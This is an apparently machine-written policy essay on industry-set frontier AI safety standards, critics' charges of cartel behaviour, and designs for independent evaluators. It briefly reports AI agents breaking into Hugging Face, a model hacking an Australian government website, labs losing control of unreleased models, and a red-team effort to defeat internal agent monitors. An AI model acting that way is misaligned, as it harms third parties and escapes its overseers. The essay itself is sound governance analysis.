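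Finally, some of the findings should go against the sponsors. If every sponsor's model passes every time, the models may be safe or the test may be too easy, and we can't tell which from the results alone. A failed test that delays a sponsor's release is much better evidence of rigour. The delay matters because a sponsor could easily arrange to fail something trivial.

Even a company that cares only about profit therefore has some reason to want a rigorous framework, because one that people see as rigged protects no one. The strength of that reason depends on how well outsiders can tell a rigorous framework from a weak one. Suppose outside trust is worth 5 to a company, a rigorous framework costs it 3 and a weak one costs it 1. Let q be the chance that outsiders recognise the weak framework as weak and withdraw their trust. The rigorous framework leaves the company with 5 − 3 = 2, and the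 weak one leaves it with 5(1 − q) − 1 on average, so the rigorous framework is more profitable only if q is above 0.4. If q is 0.2, the weak framework leaves the company with 3, and a purely self-interested company would choose it.

In AI, q is probably low. Askell and colleagues doubted that customers or regulators could judge the safety of complex models, and thought that developers themselves might find it very hard. Roberts and Ziosi contrast safety standards with compatibility standards. If two railways use different gauges, everybody can see that their tracks don't connect. A weak safety test can look just like a strong one until something goes wrong, so they think companies have less incentive to write robust safety standards without outside pressure.

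Publishing reasons and allowing outsiders to repeat the tests would raise q. But a company that prefers a weak test also has a reason to withhold that information. Self-interest may keep a framework rigorous once disclosure is normal, but it's less likely to lead companies to start disclosing.

### Two firms that both gain and still disagree

Even if every proposed common standard would leave every firm better off, the firms may still disagree about which one to adopt. If firm A has worked hardest on preventing cyberattacks and firm B on preventing biological misuse, each would prefer a common test that focuses on what it already does well.

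| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Common test on A's terms | 3 | 1 |
| Common test on B's terms | 1 | 3 |
| No common test | 0 | 0 |

Once the firms have settled on a test, neither wants to abandon it, because a firm that did would get a payoff of 0. This differs from the safety race, in which each company is tempted to cut corners while the others stay careful. Here the problem is deciding who writes the test. If A convenes the consortium and circulates a finished draft, B can sign and get 1 or refuse and get 0. B therefore signs, and both firms gain, though A gains three times as much as B.

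The firms could divide the benefit more evenly. They could toss a coin to decide whose terms to use, which gives each an average payoff of 2, or A could write the test and make B a payment worth 1, perhaps by covering more of the consortium's budget. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely when the parties can redistribute the gains from it. But A has little reason to offer anything if it expects B to sign anyway.

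B might refuse if it cares about A's lead as well as its own payoff. Askell and colleagues count "an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation, yet they assume in their own model of a race that companies care about their rank. If a test on A's terms makes A's product look safer and draws customers away from B, B has good reason to worry about the gap. Suppose B subtracts some fraction w of A's lead from its own payoff. A test on A's terms is then worth 1 − 2w to B, which is worse than no test if w exceeds one half.

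Meta may have made a calculation like this, though its stated reasons are different. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Anthropic is closer to A's position. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its leaders can be sincere about the risks and still gain most from a standard modelled on what Anthropic already does.

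The table also leaves out the public's payoffs. A successful price-fixing agreement benefits every firm in it too, and Askell and colleagues observe that price wars, which are bad for the firms involved, are mostly good for consumers. A common safety test might be worth 5 to the public on B's terms and only 1 on A's. A weak test could even leave the public worse off than no test, if it reassured a government that would otherwise have required something stronger. The firms' own payoffs give them no reason to choose the test that is best for the public.

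## The case that the convening firms will set terms that suit themselves

Critics of the planned standards body often accuse its conveners of forming a "cartel" or seeking "regulatory capture". They use these terms for three different charges, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong. The charges are that members will choose tests their own models already pass, that they will set requirements their rivals can't afford to meet, and that lawmakers will treat the private body as the reason not to legislate.

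### Leniency

Civil-society groups make this charge most directly. On 16 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed its work with Google and Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They argued that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI 2026). They wanted binding government standards and independent audits of the models. Their main evidence was that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. That record is a good reason for distrust, though it doesn't show what tests the same companies would write.

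Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) concerns the June 2026 G7 summit, where Hassabis called for a US-led standards body. Industry standards mostly deal with how a technology works and seldom with its effects on the people who depend on it. The paper argues that if the new body kept to technical questions, the companies would get "the appearance of accountability but without substance". On this view, the standards would be lenient because of the subjects they left out. A consortium could write a very demanding test for prompt injection and still have no rule about how a developer treats the smaller firms that build on its models.

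Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He told Tom's Hardware in November (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held", but he opposed letting them form a "safety cartel". He said the companies lack large, lasting advantages over competitors and that cheaper models threaten them. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act as an alternative, because legislators rather than developers decided that companies must test their models and report serious incidents. His objection covers both lenient standards and the exclusion of competitors, since a company that decides what risk is acceptable may also be deciding who can compete.

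### Exclusion

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, made the charge of exclusion at length on 13 September in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez defends the word "cartel" with two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three rating firms an official designation. By his account it never published criteria for earning the designation, and 25 years later there were still only three designated firms. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the rating firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers lobbied for an exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were complex,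 safety-critical machines and that manufacturers should control who was qualified to sell and service them. The bond case is closer to SAFA, which would decide who qualifies as an auditor. But a government regulator created that barrier, so public regulation could carry the same risk.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the argument from cost. He made an early version of it in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In a September 2026 post, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary. He also objected to using outside evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David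 Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

Sacks was most precise after Amodei published the second part of his essay at the end of November. According to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, he wrote that the proposed duties "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He was attacking a plan for legislation, not SAFA, but his reasoning applies to any duty that costs every company the same.

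Suppose an assessment costs $5 million. That price is invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*. Cohere had reportedly reached $240 million, according to BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI*. The smallest company in the table is hypothetical.

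| Annual revenue | One $5 million assessment | Ten assessments |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.008% of revenue | 0.08% |
| $240 million | 2% | 21% |
| $50 million | 10% | 100% |

The last column addresses Sacks's point about custom models. A company with one family of general models might need one or two assessments a year, while one that adapts models for each customer might need dozens if the standard treats every adaptation as a new model. Cohere specialises in smaller, custom models for businesses, so the definition of "a model" could matter more to it than the price of a test.

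Real costs might also be much higher. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, the average cost of $200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue and would be more than 80% of Cohere's.

A fixed cost doesn't have to fall equally on every company, however. A levy of 0.025% of revenue would raise about $16.3 million from the three companies in the table, enough for one assessment each, and the smallest would contribute $12,500. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) favors product liability over audits because liability grows with what a product does. But a company pays damages only after its product has hurt someone, which is a serious drawback if the harm might be catastrophic.

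Delay is another problem. In August, Sacks compared the idea of a FINRA for AI to the DMV, the American vehicle-licensing office notorious for its queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece that quotes him at length, reports his prediction that models would line up for tests and that the delay would help China. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is in the queue has nothing to sell.

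### Displacement

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". A private standard and a law could exist side by side, so anyone who argues that the standard would displace the law has to explain how. One explanation is that legislators, who have limited time and face pressure from both sides, can point to a private body when they would rather not act. Brookings makes this argument when it warns that purely technical standards would give governments "cover".

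李 quotes a similar doubt from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Some politicians treat voluntary promises as an alternative to law. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called for voluntary commitments while members of Congress were introducing bills with mandatory safeguards. Johnson may well have opposed the bills anyway. The White House's instruction that the three companies agree on standards first is better evidence, because it made government action wait for the companies to agree. But the draft executive order had already stalled by then, so SAFA didn't cause the delay, though it could prolong it.

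The groups that wrote to the Senate also feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. A consortium could contribute to this by supplying a weak standard for Congress to adopt.

### How a convener gets its way without a majority

SAFA might eventually have so many members that the three conveners hold a small share of the votes, but they could still have considerable influence, beginning with the first draft. Suppose a consortium has 15 voting members, including three conveners, and changing the conveners' draft takes eight votes. Opponents of a clause need eight of the 12 other members to change it, while the conveners need only five of them to keep it. If a change takes ten votes, the conveners need only three. The draft also determines what the members spend their time on. If it leaves out a danger, someone else has to notice, write the missing test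 and persuade busy people to consider it.

The conveners also choose the founding members, who then vote on the rules for admitting everyone else. If the conveners invite companies with products and worries like their own, those companies will tend to agree with them without being asked to. Gomez's bond-rating example suggests that an initial selection can last a long time.

Staff and data may matter more than votes, and the large developers have much of both. A convening firm that lends five engineers full time will do most of the drafting, while a small company may be able to spare one person for an afternoon a month. The convening firm also decides which of its records of attempted misuse to share. If it shares only failed attacks, the committee could easily write a weak test in good faith.

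Someone has to define which models count as "frontier". aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a competitor's model clears it. A low cutoff can hurt a competitor by making it pay for tests, while a high one spares it that cost but may deny it a mark of approval that large customers want.

### Whether the charges fit together

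A lenient standard can still keep firms out, because the difficulty of a test is separate from the cost of proving that you passed it. A standard could require an approved auditor, a permanent compliance office and hundreds of pages of documentation, yet set a limit that every current model meets.

| | Cheap to prove compliance | Costly to prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for a model to pass** | Leniency | Leniency and exclusion |
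| **Hard for a model to pass** | Neither | Exclusion |

A hard, cheap test belongs in the "neither" cell, but it may still keep some companies out. If it measures a real danger, it keeps them out because they are unsafe. The rating agencies, as Gomez describes them, combined leniency with exclusion, since rivals could not get the designation and the agencies that had it gave generous grades. But the excluded rivals were other evaluators, not other bond issuers.

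A standard can also be easier for the firms that write it to meet than for their competitors. For example, a rule might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that runs its models on its own servers can do this easily, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. Such a rule would suit the main commercial products of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and shut out open-weight competitors. It would also address a real problem, since Tom's Hardware describes open-weight models that other people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Readers couldn't tell from the rule's text whether the firms were persuaded by the safety benefit or the commercial advantage.

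The claims that the firms will exclude rivals and that they will displace legislation are harder to reconcile. A rival can ignore a voluntary body more easily than a law, so exclusion becomes a much greater danger once a law makes the body's standard compulsory. But such a law would mean that the body had not displaced legislation. Both could still happen at different times, if the body first delayed a law and later supplied its text.

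Sacks and the civil-society groups disagree about whether the government should have authority over AI safety. In August Sacks called the "self" in self-regulation a "total fig leaf" for a new government agency that would approve models before release. The groups that wrote to the Senate want the government to have that kind of authority. Sacks's complaint fits Hassabis's original proposal better than it fits SAFA, which the companies plan to run without the government.

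### What the companies and their defenders reply

Anthropic answers the exclusion charge by saying that small companies would be exempt. Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, according to Kahn. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Hassabis's proposal also exempted start-ups. An exemption for revenue below $500 million would cover both of the smaller companies in the fixed-cost table, which would greatly weaken Sacks's argument in their case.

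An exemption based on capability might not last. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If a standard covered every model more capable than today's best, many open-weight developers would come under it within about half a year. The cutoff could rise as the frontier advances, but then a model dangerous enough to need testing this year might be exempt next year without having become any safer. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates worry about small models that people can download and modify, so exemptions carry safety risks too.

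Open membership is a weaker defence. If the body published its admission criteria, this would help with the complaint that conveners pick their friends, but members who join late would still be working from someone else's draft with fewer staff. Brookings wants to include government and civil society, but they would need their own technical staff, or money to hire them, to do more than comment.

The companies can answer the charge that a consortium would displace government regulation by pointing out that they have asked for binding law. Amodei has asked Congress for it. Brookings quotes Altman telling the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." ETV Bharat reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on the US government to establish safety standards and a regulator. A company would be unlikely to say these things so often if it wanted a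 consortium to keep the government away.

A company that calls for regulation might still want a weak law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that thezvi, in *AI #191*, described as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen accused large technology companies of fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then asking the government for help. Townhall's column on regulatory capture noted that Amodei's September essay left out product liability. The clauses a company supports or tries to remove are therefore more informative than its general call for law.

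A commercial motive doesn't show that a standard is wrong. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies calling for a slower pace have both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". A test that detects dangerous models does so whether or not the company that wrote it profits. The critics have interests as well. Gomez competes with the conveners, Sacks is an investor, and Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. Dismissing the standard because of the conveners' motives would mean dismissing much of the criticism for the same reason. Their commercial motive does justify scrutinising the standard more closely and demanding that they explain choices that favour them.

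### What would count as evidence

SAFA has published no tests or membership rules, so leniency and exclusion are predictions about it.

| Charge | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Outside testers who try harder find serious failures in models that passed | Members' models fail and members delay releases; the body tightens a test once every member passes |
| Exclusion | Small developers face costly duties that address no identifiable danger, and some withdraw products because of them | Conveners accept fees in proportion to revenue; outsiders win changes that cost the conveners something |
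| Displacement | Officials or legislators cite the body when they drop or delay a bill | Legislatures pass binding rules after the body starts work, especially rules stricter than its own |

If a small company left the market, investigators would need to compare the requirement with the risk it was meant to reduce, and ask whether a cheaper test would have found the same problems. The exit alone would not prove that the requirement had forced the company out, because its product might have been dangerous or its business failing anyway.

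Displacement is the hardest charge to test because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the private body. On 10 November 2026, less than seven weeks after the report on SAFA, Australia announced a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also describes an unusual local reason, which is that an OpenAI model had hacked into an Australian government website in June and OpenAI didn't notify the government until September. Australia's decision shows that a planned American consortium need not stop other countries from regulating, but it is weak evidence about Congress. Ya Libnan's count of no new laws in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay is also weak evidence, since Congress can easily take that long over a bill when no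 private alternative exists. It would be much stronger evidence if a sponsor withdrew a bill and named SAFA as the reason.

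## The case that industry may pay but must not choose the tests or the testers

Testing frontier models is expensive, and the companies that build them have most of the money. Critics worry mainly about what those companies would do with control over a standard. One response is to have the companies pay for the testing but give control of the standard to someone else.

Evaluating an AI system involves four powers: paying for the evaluation, choosing who carries it out, writing the test, and deciding what the public gets to read. Supporters of this view would leave developers with only the first. They argue that developers should pay instead of taxpayers because developers create the risk, profit from it and know more about it than anyone else. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point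 to American drug companies, which have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their clinical trials. The regulator still decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Supporters agree much less about how far AI developers must give up the other three powers.

### Licences, audits, embedded staff and a public agency

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed outside body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified requirements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed an early version. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a policy non-profit that promotes IVOs. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards and audit developers that opted in once a year. In return, a developer couldn't be sued for injuries or losses caused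 by customers who misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball wants these bodies to compete on cost and method. An outside body would write the test, but the developer would choose the body and might well choose the most lenient one. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if the commission found a body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

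How well this deters depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose losing the protection would cost a developer 25 times what it saves each year by using a lenient body. The developer does better with the lenient body unless the chance of revocation is above 4% a year. Ball wants revocation only for serious misconduct, so the real chance could easily be lower. And if most of the large developers used the same lenient body, the commission might be reluctant to strip so much of the industry of protection at once.

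Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice away from the developer. A law would make companies pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and an administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign the work. Evaluators would bid with a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A developer could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't ask for a more lenient one. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for passing a model or for finding more failures. The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, already has a similar separation. Vehicle makers and the US government share its funding, and independent committees review the projects.

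Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer might benefit from withholding records. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full findings, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator had tested, the result and its limits. The authors work in AI evaluation, so a compulsory fund would create demand for their kind of work.

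*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how much an evaluation proves. It recommends that audits cover a company's security, decision-making and internal use of AI as well as the models it sells, and it sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. The top two levels need methods that don't exist yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

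They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. The grades are useful because a company could have hidden something and still received a clean report at level 1, and a reader who saw only the word "passed" wouldn't know that.

Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They would add a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would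 approve its standards.

Embedded evaluators have the employee-like access that Amodei promised outsiders at Anthropic, but the developer still decides which evaluators get it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that outsiders who test a model through an external interface can't see how the developer uses it internally or whether the developer's monitoring systems catch misbehaving AI agents. They recommend continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction mattered to the conclusions.

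The strongest arrangement would be a public agency with power to block a release. Developers could fund it through fees, as drug companies do, while its own staff wrote the tests and made the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Federal policy has moved the other way. The technology news site TNW reports that the White House cut a mandatory 90-day review of new models to a voluntary 30-day one and substituted collaboration for formal authority to evaluate them.

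| Version | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who writes the test | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed bodies | Developer, as customer | Developer, from those with a licence | The licensed body | The body, which publishes its standards and grants or revokes certificates |
| Pooled fund | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Fund administrator | Evaluator, within minimum requirements set by a standards body | Evaluator, with full findings for the oversight body and a public statement |
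| Graded audits | Developer, until someone devises an alternative | Developer, under standard terms that limit shopping around | Auditor | Auditor and developer, who may publish a summary or redacted version |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer | Evaluator | Evaluator, with limited redaction by the developer |
| Public agency | Developers' fees or taxpayers | Agency | Agency | Agency |

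Only the pooled fund and the public agency would fully separate paying from choosing. The other versions rely on the evaluator to stay honest even though the developer can decide not to invite it back.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether that matters comes from a 2013 study in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as AI developers do now.

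The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, paid a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for readings close to the repeated ones. The researchers took independent readings at plants under the old system too, to measure how far its auditors' readings were from the true values.

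Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported about 7% of readings for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, as over the limit, but about 59% were over it when measured independently. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so it's unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

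Average pollution from the plants also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the variation between plants, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. This is stronger evidence than more truthful reports alone, because it means the reports changed what the factories did.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A pooled fund for AI testing that left out re-checks would copy only part of the combination that worked in Gujarat.

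### What carries over to AI

The incentive carries over most easily, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to avoid displeasing it, whatever the evaluator is measuring. Assigning evaluators at random would remove much of that reason, as would paying them from a fund the developer doesn't control.

Re-checks are harder to apply to AI testing. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same quantity in the same chimney. If the auditor had reported 140 and the team found 300, someone had to explain the difference. An AI test has no settled physical quantity to measure again. As METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, the result can vary enormously with a scoring choice that an evaluator could defend either way. If two evaluators disagreed that much about a model, a supervisor couldn't conclude that either had been dishonest.

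A supervisor could fix the method in advance and have a second evaluator rerun the same tasks on the same version of the model. That would catch invented results, and it's a good reason to require a written plan. Hidden failures are harder to catch when failures are rare, because two honest evaluators can get different results by chance. Suppose one evaluator finds no failures in 100 attempts and another finds two in 100. If the true failure rate is 1% and the attempts are independent, an evaluator would find no failures 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The second evaluator would therefore need many more attempts to show that the first had hidden anything.

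Even a perfect rerun shows only that the evaluator followed the method, not that the method measures the danger. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where supervisors mix simulated cases into routine work without telling staff which are which. For AI, someone could give an evaluator a model with a deliberate flaw and see whether the evaluator found and reported it. This would test both competence and honesty, but only for the kinds of flaw someone had thought to plant.

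A Gujarati auditor who lost one client could find another among hundreds of plants. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends one may lose a large part of its future work. Random assignment among three or four qualified evaluators wouldn't hide much from a developer that already knew all of them.

Finally, the factories were reporting to a regulator that could punish them. A true report about an AI model will have less effect if it goes only to the company's own managers, who may already know what it contains.

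### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei made a unilateral promise meant to let outsiders verify whether a developer followed its own safety practices. The second part of his essay discussed legislation, which could turn such a promise into a duty for all developers.

METR had already tried the idea twice. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

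The OpenAI investigation shows how much can depend on access and time. The researchers planned to spend two days at the company but ended up spending six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records they had received, and a more complete set arrived only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on incomplete transcripts. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

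Anthropic chose a much larger firm as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which The American Conservative wrongly described as a $1 billion fee from Anthropic to Accenture. Anthropic will still pay Accenture directly for its work. It said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from government.

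The payment may be a smaller problem than Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced an expanded commercial partnership in which Accenture would set up a business group around Claude and about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could hurt a product that another part of its company helps to sell.

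On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter about what independence requires. One of its conditions was that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture fails that condition if it is read literally. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring a company's auditors from also selling it certain other services.

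ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to work with other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers. Anthropic was also discussing parts of the work with METR, which would fund its own work. A second evaluator with different funders might publish something the first had missed or toned down, especially if both examined some of the same systems.

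### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

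Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. Reuters doesn't say which rule applies to Faculty. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made major redactions.

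Companies have a real interest in confidentiality, because an evaluator with an employee's access will see research that a rival would pay well for, and some evaluators will work for several developers. But a detail about how a developer trains or monitors a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. A rule that lets the developer remove "confidential information" therefore does little to resolve this conflict unless someone other than the developer can decide what is confidential.

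Two of the protections under discussion have drawbacks. Developers might have their own employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. They might also bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would tie each evaluator more closely to a single developer and make it harder to compare practices across the industry.

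A developer can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their OpenAI report in response to the company's comments. They said that the report lost nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redacted material, and they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that they made some of their choices because they worried that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry is sensible, but it means that two careful organisations that took no money from the company partly considered its future cooperation when deciding how to write.

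Evaluators also need the developer's staff to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) doesn't settle who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from employees, whatever their contracts allow. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would help whichever account is correct.

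### What the audit laws require

Several American states have passed laws on independent evaluation, and they differ most in whether they make it mandatory. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets an organisation earn official designation as an independent verification organisation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The two laws could help a customer or court tell a qualified evaluator from an unqualified one, but neither requires developers to be evaluated.

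Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year covering how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. But the law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, so the developer will choose the firm and presumably pay it. Unless the state interprets "financially independent" very strictly, Illinois will require audits under the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

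The proposed FRONTIER AI Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July, would give the government a larger role in writing the tests and deciding who is qualified to run them. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards, and the Commerce Department would license IVOs. The largest frontier developers would undergo an assessment every six months. An earlier discussion draft from the same two members would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would have stopped developers from suing to punish an unwelcome finding, but it would also have protected careless evaluators.

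Developers have supported much of this legislation. Anthropic backed both California laws in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. OpenAI has also told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. This support counts somewhat against the idea that developers want only voluntary tests, although none of these measures clearly stops a developer from choosing its own evaluator.

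Under the bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That means a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator reported serious but smaller dangers, the bill would give the government no power to act on them. A high trigger is easier to defend when a wrong decision could keep a useful product off the market. But this one also depends heavily on the word "imminent", which an evaluator would find hard to turn into a test.

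### Too few evaluators, and too close to the laboratories

One objection is that there aren't enough people to do this. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its first embedded assessment used one of them. But METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026.

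Whether the shortage of evaluators makes the system unworkable depends on what they have to cover. Suppose eight developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes four people six months. That is 32 people working full time, fewer than METR employs now. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a system limited to frontier AI is feasible. Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to examine risky uses of AI in schools, hiring and other fields. They have a strong case that people encounter most of AI's harms there, but covering those uses would take far more evaluators than the frontier alone, with many more kinds of expertise.

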